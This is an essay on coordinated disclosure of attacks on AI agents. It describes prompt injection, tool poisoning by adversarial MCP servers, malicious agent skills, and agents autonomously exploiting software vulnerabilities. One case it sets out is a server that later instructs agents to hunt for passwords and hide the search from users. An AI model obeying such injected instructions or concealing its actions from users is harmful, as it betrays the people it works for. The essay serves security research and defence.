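# Disclosing attacks on AI agents: why researchers publish threats, what they withhold, and the rules they follow

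## What it means to disclose an attack on an AI agent

Vulnerability disclosure means telling a computer system's maker, its users, or the public about a weakness in the system. Security researchers have argued for decades about how to do this, and most now follow roughly the same routine for ordinary software. That routine is less suited to AI agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as answer questions.

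### Agents, harnesses and tool servers

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can also read files, send messages or run commands. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the harness. According to *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, a Help Net Security article on the work of Elad Meged of Novee Security, the model generates an intention and the harness turns it into a command, a file read or a network request. The harness also holds the permissions, such as which tools the agent may use and which actions need approval. It is the security boundary when no person checks each step.

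Many agents also use tool servers, which are programs that give them access to outside tools or data, such as a calendar or a customer database. Agents often connect to these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. The person who runs a tool server may be a stranger, and possibly a hostile one. An adversarial server is a tool server built to make the agents that connect to it act against their users.

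In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a lentil soup recipe, and the cook has written at the bottom of the page that every summary must end with a fact about penguins. If the summary ends with one, the cook has injected a prompt. The agent treated the cook's sentence as an instruction from its user, so the cook didn't need to break into anything. The same mistake could do real damage if the agent can open its user's mailbox.

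MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues types of software weakness, has an entry for this weakness. The copy kept online by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, explains that the malicious instructions are in plain human language and that the model often has no way to tell them apart from legitimate ones.

### What counts as a vulnerability

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US-funded body at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and companies handle newly discovered vulnerabilities. CERT/CC acknowledges that vulnerabilities are hard to define, but its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* gives a working definition: a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker do things the system would not normally allow.

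People who work on AI safety need a wider vocabulary, because much of what worries them involves no attacker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common way of reporting AI problems, uses "flaw" as its broadest term. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability" for threats to software.

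Safety engineers and security researchers use the same words but habitually ask different questions. If an agent misreads a request and deletes a folder of photographs, a safety engineer will look for the hazard behind the incident. A security researcher is more likely to ask whether an outsider could cause the deletion on purpose, and if not, to call it a bug and move on. Here, "vulnerability" has the security researcher's meaning, a weakness that an attacker can use, and "flaw" means any other weakness.

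Whether a problem counts as a vulnerability can decide whether it enters the public record. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which dates from 1999, gives each listed software vulnerability an identifier so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability much as Longpre and colleagues define a "flaw", except that the policy violated must be a security policy. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may well have a flaw that doesn't qualify as a vulnerability.

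Prompt injection is a borderline case. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and similar model failures look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE definition. The CVE Program forbids the organisations that assign identifiers from deciding based on the type of technology alone, and it names artificial intelligence as an example. CVE records do include prompt injections. GCVE, another public vulnerability database, reproduces a February 2025 CVE record for GitLab, a platform for storing and discussing code, where an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion.

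NVIDIA could accept that record without giving up its argument, because the record covers an application with version numbers, not a model. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the programme's AI working group similarly held that most problems arise in the applications of models. The group's guidance on when such cases deserve an identifier was still a draft at that meeting. So a researcher who wants an identifier for a prompt injection does best to point to a product whose design let the injection do harm.

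When a researcher finds a vulnerability, it is a zero-day as long as no fix is available. To convince the vendor (the company or project that maintains the product), she builds a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack. She and the vendor then agree on an embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* defines this as an informal agreement to publish nothing about the vulnerability until a later point, and distinguishes it from a non-disclosure agreement, which is a binding contract. The embargo also covers exploits, including the proof of concept. When it ends, the vendor publishes an advisory, a public notice of what is wrong and what users should do about it, often with a CVE identifier reserved in advance.

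### Three inherited policies

Locksmiths argued in the nineteenth century over whether to reveal the weaknesses of locks or keep them within the trade. Software weaknesses can also be kept secret. CERT/CC notes that some vendors prefer this because it protects their secrets, and that some researchers prefer it too. People who sell attacks or plan to use them also have obvious reasons for secrecy. But customers cannot demand a fix for a weakness they don't know about, and someone else may find the same weakness and exploit it unhindered.

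Under full disclosure, the opposite policy, the researcher publishes everything at once, including the proof of concept, and gives the vendor less than a day's warning or none. Supporters argue that customers have a right to know about flaws in the products they use, and that publicity makes vendors work faster. But attackers can also read the publication, and they may be able to use it before the vendor can write and test a fix.

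Under the third policy, the researcher tells the vendor first and the public later. Its institutional history begins with the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted the early internet in November 1988. The American defence research agency DARPA responded by setting up CERT/CC, which has coordinated disclosures ever since, according to its own *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, published an essay against full disclosure, which he called "information anarchy", and the vendor-first policy came to be called "responsible disclosure". The following year, a mailing list called Full Disclosure opened for people who supported the practice Culp had criticised.

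In 2010, a Google researcher posted the details of a Windows vulnerability to that mailing list after he and Microsoft failed to agree on a timeline for a fix, according to SC Magazine's *Microsoft announces coordinated plan for bug reporting*. Soon afterwards, Microsoft dropped "responsible" from "responsible disclosure". Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), by Katie Moussouris, explained that the term was too subjective. In Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*, the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi said the old name implied that anything outside Microsoft's strict definition was irresponsible. CERT/CC also prefers "coordinated" because, in its view, "responsible" turns a practical problem into a dispute about who is good and who is bad.

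How much changed besides the name is debatable. Microsoft added one rule, which lets the researcher and vendor publish details before a patch exists if attacks are already under way. But Dai Zovi called the plan "more evolutionary than revolutionary", and CERT/CC treats the two terms as synonyms.

Who decides when a researcher can publish matters more than what the practice is called. In the vendors' usual version of responsible disclosure, as Microsoft described it, the researcher told only the vendor until a patch appeared, so a slow vendor could delay publication for as long as it liked. In CERT/CC's version, the researcher proposes a date and may publish then even if the vendor objects or has never replied. Google and others later turned such dates into standing deadlines. This right to publish without the vendor's agreement may well have done more than any change of name to persuade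 researchers to tell the vendor first. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI programming tools, still uses the older name, "responsible disclosure", for its own conduct.

### Where agents strain the process

Coordinated disclosure requires the researcher to work out whom to notify. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the roles: a finder, a reporter, a vendor, a deployer who has to install the fix, and a coordinator who helps the others. A word processor usually has one vendor, but an agent may combine one company's model with another's harness, tool servers run by third parties, and the deployer's own settings.

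Ordinary software has supply chains too, and CERT/CC provides for vendors who must wait for a supplier's fix before they can make their own. With agents, though, it may be hard to identify any one part as defective. Meged, who tested products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told Help Net Security that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism, and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness determined what to trust and how decisions that each looked reasonable combined to cause a leak. Whether a behaviour is the vendor's problem or the customer's can also depend on settings, because the CVE Program advises counting insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user has made.

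An exploit for ordinary software is usually code, or input that no innocent user would type, but a prompt injection may be a polite sentence in English. Researchers often publish the idea of an attack and withhold the code, as *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* does. Turning the idea into a working attack can take a lot of skilled work for a conventional exploit. It probably takes much less for some prompt injections, because a reader who understands the idea can write the sentence.

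These attacks are also difficult for vendors to fix, since there may be no faulty line of code to correct. A vendor may instead add a filter that looks for suspicious text. Under the CVE Program's rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, so a researcher who defeats the filter may not be able to register the bypass. Whether prompt injection can be completely fixed is disputed.

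An attack on an agent may also succeed only some of the time. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same text can take over an agent on one attempt and do nothing on the next. A vendor who tries the proof of concept once, sees nothing and closes the report may be making an honest mistake. The same randomness makes a fix hard to check. If an attack works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, then even without a fix it will fail ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). The vendor would need 59 failed attempts in a row to bring that probability below 5 per cent.

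A useful report has to give the attack's success rate, the number of attempts and the exact system tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it, whether through a website, an API or someone else's product.

Finally, one attack may work on many vendors' products. Meged found the same pattern of weakness at all three companies and suspects the cause is a shared assumption in how the industry builds harnesses. Longpre and colleagues point out that companies do not pass reports on to other developers by default, so whoever finds such a flaw must notify each affected developer separately. If a dozen competitors agree to an embargo, any one of them can end it early by publishing an advisory, which may alert attackers to the flaw in the others' products.

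The CVE Program, which catalogues vulnerabilities, requires a single identifier when several products share vulnerable code. Products built on MCP are more likely to share only a specification. In that case, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier if the specification can be used securely, and all of them share one if it can't. This is awkward because someone has to judge whether secure use is possible before anyone can count the vulnerabilities.

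*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a related problem with agents that carry out attacks, rather than agents that are attacked. It calls responsible disclosure practically infeasible for a general-purpose attacking tool because the tool has no particular target, so there is no specific maker to warn. A researcher with an attack that works on agents in general knows at least some of the makers, but there may be too many to warn.

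### Whom to tell, when to publish, how much to publish

Each inherited policy combines decisions about whom to tell, when to tell them, and how much to reveal, though a researcher can make each decision separately. Full disclosure, for example, means telling everyone everything immediately. CERT/CC already separates these decisions to some extent. Its embargo model covers when people may publish and leaves what they publish to other arrangements. Its list of policies also includes limited disclosure, in which the researcher announces a vulnerability but withholds the proof of concept or other technical details while the vendor prepares a fix.

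*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) concerns attacks in which an agent's safety check approves one action and the agent carries out another. It names users, the maintainers of the affected components, model providers and the operators of MCP servers as stakeholders. The researchers sent nine private reports to eight projects, and their policy was to report each security problem to the maintainers as soon as they had confirmed it. They left one finding unreported, partly because an attacker in a position to use it would already control the agent's action. They published while some reports were still open. For those cases, they replaced the component's name with a letter and left the triggering inputs out of the accompanying files.

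For *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, researchers reported new vulnerabilities to the vendors at least 90 days before publication. They verified the patches before giving details and did not release any attack code.

A researcher who publishes early can compensate by withholding details. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, for example, refers to components by letter instead of by name. The drawback is that a company running one of these components cannot tell from the paper that it is affected, so it has no particular reason to switch the component off while the maintainers work on a fix.

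## The argument for publishing known threats

That company is the kind of reader researchers have in mind when they publish: somebody who runs an exposed system and doesn't know it. Their argument is easiest to make for a known threat, a class of attack that someone has already described in public, even though particular systems remain open to it. It has four premises:

1. Attackers know the threat or can soon find it.
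2. Many defenders do not know it.
3. Defenders can act on a description, even without a vendor's fix.
4. Publication adds less to attacks than it adds to defence.

The argument assumes that an attack is public enough for criminals to know about it, but that defenders haven't heard of it. These assumptions are in some tension. The best explanation is probably that attackers go looking for ways in and need only one that works, while the administrator of a company's agents has other work to do and would have to learn about all of them. But the more widely known a threat is, the less anyone, attacker or defender, can learn from another paper about it.

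### How two papers make the case

*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* concedes that describing a way round an agent's safety check also helps attackers, since people use the affected software today. The researchers publish anyway because "defenders cannot fix a class of failure they cannot name". Earlier advisories had treated each case as a separate bug, so a maintainer who fixed one had little reason to look for others. The researchers could also offer a defence that stopped every attack they had built.

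This is mostly an argument about what defenders lack. The researchers don't claim that criminals already use the technique, so their case for publishing depends on the defence being more useful to readers than the attack. They also admit that withholding component names is an imperfect precaution, because a reader may recognise a component from how they describe its behaviour.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, puts more weight on what attackers can already do. Anthropic, an AI company, had released interviews with professionals, and Li found that AI agents with web search could identify some of the people interviewed. In the ethics section, Li judges that publishing the attack adds limited risk to what already existed. The agents are widely available, and the attack needs no special infrastructure or advanced skill, so a motivated attacker could plausibly discover it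 and might already have done so. Publication also lets other researchers measure the threat and work on mitigations.

Li nevertheless withheld the detailed prompts and the procedure, partly because the attack is so easy to carry out. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about added risk. Withholding the prompts protects people only if some attackers would not work them out on their own, and in that case publishing them would have added to the risk. Perhaps attackers differ in how much trouble they will take. Someone with a grudge against a particular interviewee may spend an evening working out the prompts, while someone who is merely curious will try only if there are prompts to copy.

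Li's case is also weaker because defenders can do less. The people at risk are the interviewees, and they can't take back a transcript that strangers have already downloaded. Publication is probably more useful to whoever decides whether to release the next set of interviews.

### What attackers know or can find

Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to settle an older version of this dispute in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Computer security experts often said "there is no security through obscurity," while military planners said "loose lips sink ships." Swire argued that each slogan is right under certain conditions, because disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, and the setting determines which it helps more.

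In Swire's model, secrecy is most valuable against a first attack. Suppose a landowner digs a pit and covers it with leaves. The first burglar may fall in, but the second will see a hole. A secret therefore loses value as attacks increase, as attackers learn more from each attempt, and as they share what they learn. It keeps more of its value if the defender can change the defence between attacks, such as by digging a new pit.

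Secrecy does little to protect software, because an attacker can get a copy and attack it thousands of times at home without anyone noticing. The same is true of agents whose harnesses and tool servers are open source. Secrecy helps somewhat more when an agent runs on a company's own computers, because the attacker has to experiment where the company can watch, and the company can close the account or change the system.

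Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, was less sure that attackers would find what researchers find. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004) compares two scenarios for the same vulnerability. In the first, a researcher finds and publishes it, and attackers use it against people who haven't yet installed the fix. In the second, no researcher looks for it, and it does harm only if an attacker discovers it. The first scenario is better only if attackers were likely enough to find the vulnerability themselves. If a program contains thousands of undiscovered vulnerabilities, the one a researcher removes is probably not the one an attacker would have found next. Rescorla searched vulnerability records for signs that researchers were using up the supply, and found weak evidence at best.

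Later studies tried to measure how often different people find the same vulnerability. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private stockpile of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of the underlying vulnerabilities within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, reported a higher rate, with 15 to 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in its sample independently rediscovered within a year. The two studies looked at different sets of vulnerabilities, and owners of a stockpile may well keep the ones that seem hardest to find.

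On either figure, when one person finds a vulnerability, usually nobody else finds it within a year, which supports Rescorla's argument. But both studies concern single vulnerabilities, and both predate AI models that can search for them. Two attackers who use the same model to search the same program may well find the same vulnerability, so rediscovery has probably become more common since 2017.

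A class of attack is also easier to find than any one vulnerability, because an attacker who sees one example can generalise from it. Tool poisoning, in which a tool server hides hostile instructions in a tool's description, is prompt injection in a new place. The general idea of hiding instructions in material that an agent retrieves dates to research published in 2023, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026). Someone who knows that a web page can carry such instructions could easily think of trying a tool description.

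Almost by definition, then, attackers can find a known threat. Rescorla's doubt applies again when the researcher names a product. Attackers already know about prompt injection, but learning that a particular accounting agent obeys instructions in the invoices it reads may help them considerably.

### What defenders don't know

Ignorance among defenders is surprisingly hard to document. Researchers can usually see what defenders have done, and have to guess at what they know.

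*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 live tool servers reachable over the internet. Of the servers, 29 per cent relied on fixed keys or tokens, and about 30 per cent used OAuth, a standard way for users to give a program access to their accounts. About 40 per cent used neither, and many servers let anyone use their tools without authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that a July 2026 audit of 414 tool servers found signs of tool poisoning on 47, or about 11 per cent.

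Some of the people who run the unprotected servers may not know about the danger, but many must have heard the decades-old advice to put a login on anything connected to the internet. They may have been in a hurry, not cared, or had a good reason to skip it, since a server that only gives tide times, for example, has little need of a password. Publication helps only the defenders who would act if they knew about the danger, and these surveys don't show how many of the people running these servers would.

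*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* makes a narrower claim that is easier to believe, which is that maintainers had seen individual bugs but lacked a description of what the bugs had in common. A paper can supply that description, and maintainers have an obvious reason to read one about their own components.

### What defenders can do with a description

On the evening of 10 August 2026, someone used a single GitHub account to propose changes to 23 AI and developer-tool projects. Most of the changes would have connected the projects' users to an adversarial server. The server offered harmless text tools at first, and later sent agents instructions to look for passwords and keys and to hide the search from their users. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described the campaign about a day later. When Fogel reviewed the proposals, none of the projects had merged them, and 19 of the 23 were closed.

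Companies could act on Fogel's report without waiting for a vendor's patch. Fogel advised them to block the server's address, reject the proposed changes, search their own settings for the server's name, and preserve the logs of any device that had connected to it. These steps work against one server, and an attacker can change its name and address in minutes. Fogel also gave more general advice to companies that build agents, which was to record a tool's description when a user approves it and ask the user again if the description changes. This would expose any server that behaves well until it gains approval, whatever its name.

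*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because it gives figures for what happened after the researchers reported the attacks. A skill is a package of instructions, often with some code, that a user installs so an agent can do a particular job. The researchers scanned 98,380 skills from two public registries, using patterns drawn partly from published accounts of earlier attacks. The scan flagged 4,287 skills, and 762 of these did something suspicious when run. Two reviewers checked those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. Within 30 days of disclosure, 93.6 per cent of the malicious skills had disappeared.

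Published descriptions of old attacks thus helped researchers remove new ones. But the defenders in this case were specialists, and removing a skill from public view doesn't uninstall it from computers that already have it.

Ordinary administrators have a worse record. In *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003), Rescorla followed a set of servers that used OpenSSL, a popular encryption library, after its developers announced a serious vulnerability in July 2002. A fix was available, but more than two thirds of the servers were still vulnerable two weeks later. Another group of administrators acted only after a worm began exploiting the vulnerability that September. Automatic updates now install many fixes much faster, but they can't help where no fix exists.

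Publication can also lead vendors to release patches sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This helps defenders only if the vendor can write a patch.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe make this the centre of their warning to AI researchers in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They advise against simply borrowing the rules of software disclosure. Instead, they ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and can use it, and whether defenders who learn of the problem will put effort into solving it. They also ask whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws usually have a solution that is easy to spread, because the vendor can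 correct the code and send the correction to every customer. Misuse of AI often exploits people and institutions instead. For example, no vendor can send parents a patch that protects them from a caller who imitates their daughter's voice to ask for money.

Agents fall between these two cases. A check that detects changes to a tool's description is ordinary code that a vendor can write once and distribute to everyone. A model's tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads is more like the parents' trust in a familiar voice. Defenders can limit the damage by taking away the agent's permissions or having a person approve its actions, but both measures make the agent less useful, which is a reason to expect fewer defenders to adopt them.

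### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Some arithmetic shows how much defence it takes to make up for extra attacks. The following is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose publication multiplies the number of attacks by *k*. Suppose it also leads a share *s* of the targets to adopt a defence that stops a fraction *e* of the attacks on them. If attackers choose targets at random and every successful attack does the same harm, then the harm with publication, divided by the harm without it, is

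*k*(1 − *se*).

Publication reduces harm if this is less than 1, which requires *se* > 1 − 1/*k*. With *k* = 1.5, the break-even point is *se* = 1/3. Publication would break even, for example, if half the targets adopted a defence that stops two thirds of attacks.

The requirement becomes harder to meet as *k* rises. If publication doubles the number of attacks, *se* must exceed 50 per cent, and if it multiplies them by ten, *se* must exceed 90 per cent. A defence that stops 80 per cent of attacks can't offset more than a fivefold increase, even if every target adopts it. If publication increases attacks by only 5 per cent, *se* need only be about 5 per cent. A researcher who is confident that attackers already know a threat can therefore justify publishing it even if few defenders will respond.

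Timing makes the comparison less favourable. Suppose attacks rise at once to 1.5 times their previous level, while *se* climbs steadily from zero to one half over ten months and stays there. For more than six months, the rate of harm is higher than it would have been without publication, and total harm doesn't fall below the total without publication until month 15. Researchers who warn defenders privately are trying to get some of them to adopt the defence before publication.

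The formula also assumes that attackers choose targets at random. Attackers who can tell which targets lack the defence will concentrate on those, and the defence will prevent less harm than the formula suggests.

The few measurements of *k* from ordinary software vary widely. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș used records from millions of computers to study zero-days that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. In the formula, no defence could make up for an increase that large. But the ratio could be that large only because there were so few attacks before disclosure, when a handful of attackers knew about each vulnerability and used it sparingly. A threat that is already public starts with more attacks, so publication has less room to multiply them.

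An experiment with an AI attacker comes closer to isolating how much a published description helps an attacker. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang and colleagues tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 vulnerabilities that were already public. The agent exploited 87 per cent of them when given the public descriptions and 7 per cent without them. The sample is small, and the targets were ordinary software rather than AI agents. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, so they can probably do more without a description. If so, the number of attacks will grow whatever researchers publish, and each publication will account for less of the growth.

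It is therefore hard to say in general whether publication helps defenders more than it helps attackers. For a known threat described in general terms, *k* is probably close to 1, so a modest response from defenders is enough to justify publishing. For a new vulnerability in a named product, *k* may be very large, and the case for publishing depends on whether a fix reaches users first.

### Malicious tool servers after April 2025

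In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described tool poisoning. In the demonstration that Fogel recounts, an innocent-looking tool later changed its description and caused an agent to send a user's WhatsApp history to the attacker. Malicious tool servers began to appear within months. At first, this history looks like evidence that publication produces attacks.

The first well-known case was postmark-mcp, a counterfeit connector for the email service Postmark. Koi Security reported in September 2025 that an update had made it secretly copy users' outgoing emails to an outsider. In February 2026, the security company Socket described SANDWORM_MODE, a campaign of malicious software packages. According to Raj (2026), the packages stole credentials, spread themselves, and installed a malicious tool server in AI coding assistants. Deadbugz followed in August, and Fogel's article was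 the first report of it.

Chu's survey reports a much larger group of 47 malicious tool servers that researchers found on public registries. It cites Liu and colleagues for this claim, but they studied skills, confirmed 157 malicious ones, and left MCP servers out of their data. The audit in *Exposed by Design* also produced the number 47, but it took place in July 2026, after Chu's literature search ended in April, so the match looks like a coincidence. Until someone finds the original report, the 47 servers shouldn't count as evidence.

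The remaining cases came after Invariant Labs' description, but this doesn't show the description caused them. Anthropic introduced MCP only in late 2024, so there was little to attack before then. As more people installed tool servers, researchers and criminals would both have taken an interest. Because researchers announce their discoveries and criminals don't, researchers would tend to come first in the public record.

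Most of the criminals also seem to have used older methods and made little use of the latest research on agents. Chu classes postmark-mcp as tool poisoning, but a server that handles a user's email can copy it without giving the agent any instructions, and attackers were hiding malicious code in software updates long before agents existed. Raj likewise finds that much of SANDWORM_MODE was familiar from earlier campaigns. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes 703 malicious skills from a public registry, 607 of which presented an innocent-looking task that required the user or the agent to install a fake component first. It concludes that most of the sample is ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting.

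The way people search for attacks can also make it look as if attackers copied published research when they didn't. Liu and colleagues looked for patterns they already knew, and classed the 94,093 skills that matched none of them as probably harmless. Any skill that used an entirely original attack would have been among those. Such a search finds attacks that resemble published ones, whether or not the attackers had read about them. Someone may also have poisoned a tool description before April 2025 without anyone noticing, because few people were checking.

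Deadbugz is the most plausible case of copying. Its server changed its behaviour after users had begun to trust it, much as Invariant Labs' demonstration did, and Fogel notes that the account behind it was active in public discussion of AI and language models. The account's owner could easily have read about the technique. But 16 months had passed, and many other people had written about tool poisoning by then. Nobody knows what the owner would have done if Invariant Labs had not published.

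Even so, publication may well have given some attackers the idea, and the dates are compatible with that too. Showing that it did would take more direct evidence, like the evidence for the Slammer worm. In 2002 the security researcher David Litchfield published a proof of concept for a vulnerability in Microsoft's database software. Slammer spread around the world the following January, and Litchfield acknowledged that its author had apparently used his code as a template. Microsoft's patch had by then been available for six months. Fogel compares Deadbugz with Invariant Labs' demonstration but doesn't report any shared code or text.

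## What researchers hold back and why

Litchfield could have warned administrators about the vulnerability without publishing any code, and Slammer's author would then have had to write the attack without a template. Researchers who attack AI agents have the same choice. They also have options in between, because a warning can give a lot of useful detail without including a working attack.

### Levels of detail

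Suppose a researcher builds a tool server that offers train timetables but also makes some agents forward their users' email to a stranger. She could publish any of the following.

| Level of detail | In this example | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of attack | Tool servers can turn agents against their users | A reason to check which servers the company's agents use | An idea, unless the class is already known |
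| Affected products and conditions | The agents that forwarded email, with their versions and settings | A way to tell whether their own systems are at risk | A list of targets |
| Signs of the attack | The server's address, and what the forwarding looks like in a log | A way to block the attack, or to discover that it has already happened | A hint about what to change to avoid detection |
| Partial example | The server's code without the hostile text | A way to test some defences | A head start |
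| Working proof of concept | The whole server, set up to attack a test mailbox | Proof that the problem is real, and a way to check a fix | An attack that needs adapting |
| Deployable server or automated tool | A server ready for strangers to install, or a program that produces such servers | A way to test many systems quickly | An attack that takes little skill to use |

A researcher can publish some levels of detail and withhold others. Fogel published the signs of Deadbugz, a name and address. This was worthwhile because companies could search for them and the attacker already knew them. Whether to publish product names is harder to judge, because both defenders and attackers can use them to work out where to look.

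A partial example protects people only if the missing part is hard to supply. For example, most readers can fill in three words missing from a ten-word prompt injection.

Defenders also differ in how much detail they need. A vendor needs the working proof of concept, but most administrators would never run it, so researchers can send it to the vendor and publish the rest of their findings. Companies that make security scanners also need working attacks to test their products, but they wouldn't receive the proof of concept because they aren't the vendor of the vulnerable product.

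### Unpatched vulnerabilities and adversarial servers

The details of a zero-day are dangerous mainly because there is no fix, and they do much less harm once users have installed one. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) follow this reasoning in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They used Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find vulnerabilities in widely used software. They explain exactly how one of these, a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, arises, because its developers had patched it. For an unpatched bug in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps cloud customers' software apart, they give only the general kind of error and its consequence, and don't name the product. More than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, so they could say very little about those.

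*Exposed by Design* reports 68 advisories that a lone researcher filed about tool servers. When the paper appeared, 19 were public and 49 were still under a 90-day embargo. The paper explains how the tests worked and names three of the vulnerable servers, all of which had been fixed.

Attackers can still exploit a vulnerability after a fix is released, since some users never install it and attackers can study the patch to rebuild the exploit. Sometimes there is no fix. *Exposed by Design* mentions developers who have abandoned their projects while the servers keep running on the internet. When the embargo on a vulnerability in such a server ends, attackers get the details while it is still unpatched.

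An adversarial server stays dangerous for longer than an exploit that depends on one vendor's mistake, because it can work against any agent still open to the same class of attack. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built twelve such servers, one for each category of attack they identified. They tested most of them on three harnesses and five models, with 15 attempts at each combination. Six servers succeeded on every attempt in every combination tested.

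Other servers' success depended more on the harness. One that relied on a misleading tool description always worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o in a simple harness. When the researchers gave that harness the standing instructions from Cursor, a commercial programming tool, the attack worked in one attempt in 15. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may resist more of the attacks. But a more careful model wouldn't necessarily stop four of the six servers that always succeeded, because they worked by running hidden code that the harness never checked.

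A 90-day embargo makes little sense for a server like this, because no vendor is working on a patch that would protect every agent from it. The researcher has to judge when enough agents have defences, and she may never be sure. But if the server exploits a bug in one particular harness, she can treat it as a proof of concept for that bug.

### What an attacker can do with a description

Withholding an exploit but publishing a description helps more when the exploit is harder to work out from the description. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, measured that difficulty in the GPT-4 experiment mentioned earlier, which is now mostly of historical interest.

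The 15 vulnerabilities were in open-source software. Fourteen came from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper, and the researchers reproduced them in an isolated test environment. Their agent had five attempts at each. With the descriptions, it exploited 13 of the 15 at least once, which is the 87 per cent success rate, and 40 per cent of its individual attempts succeeded.

Without the descriptions, the agent had to find each vulnerability before it could exploit it. It correctly identified five of the 15 but exploited only one of those, which gives the 7 per cent success rate. The descriptions therefore seem to have helped the agent exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them, even though many public descriptions contain no instructions for an attack.

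These results may overstate the agent's ability. The researchers could include only vulnerabilities they could reproduce, and these may have been easier than average. The agent could also search the web, where it may have found other people's accounts of the vulnerabilities. Memory is a less likely explanation for its success, because eleven of the vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of them.

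Fang and colleagues withheld the agent's prompt for ethical reasons and offered it on request. But they listed the agent's tools, named the software framework, and reported that the whole program took 91 lines of code. They also described the prompt, which told the agent to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. The agent's success probably depended on its model, GPT-4, since nine other models in the same framework exploited nothing. Anyone could pay OpenAI to use GPT-4, so withholding a page or two of prompt was unlikely to stop a competent attacker.

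Later agents did not need the descriptions. Chu cites a follow-up study in which teams of agents exploited vulnerabilities that nobody had yet made public. By April 2026, Carlini and colleagues were giving Mythos Preview a program's source code and a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training made such requests in the evening and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. An earlier Anthropic model had turned vulnerabilities already found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

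These are a company's claims about its own product, and the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. But they suggest that a published description now helps the best-equipped attackers less than it used to. It may still help attackers with weaker models, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

### Findings withheld, tools released

Ethics statements tend to focus on individual findings. In several recent papers, researchers withheld those findings but released, or promised to release, the tools that produced them.

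Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran automated code analysis on 222 open-source tool servers and found at least one weakness in 191. They published only totals and trends, but their reports to the maintainers gave the file name, line number and severity of each vulnerability, along with a proof of concept. Not every project had the standard file that explains how to report a vulnerability.

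Yet Kumar and colleagues also promised to publish their list of projects and the analysis software. They describe a possible attacker who uses that software to find vulnerable servers. Such an attacker could recover much of the detail that the totals leave out.

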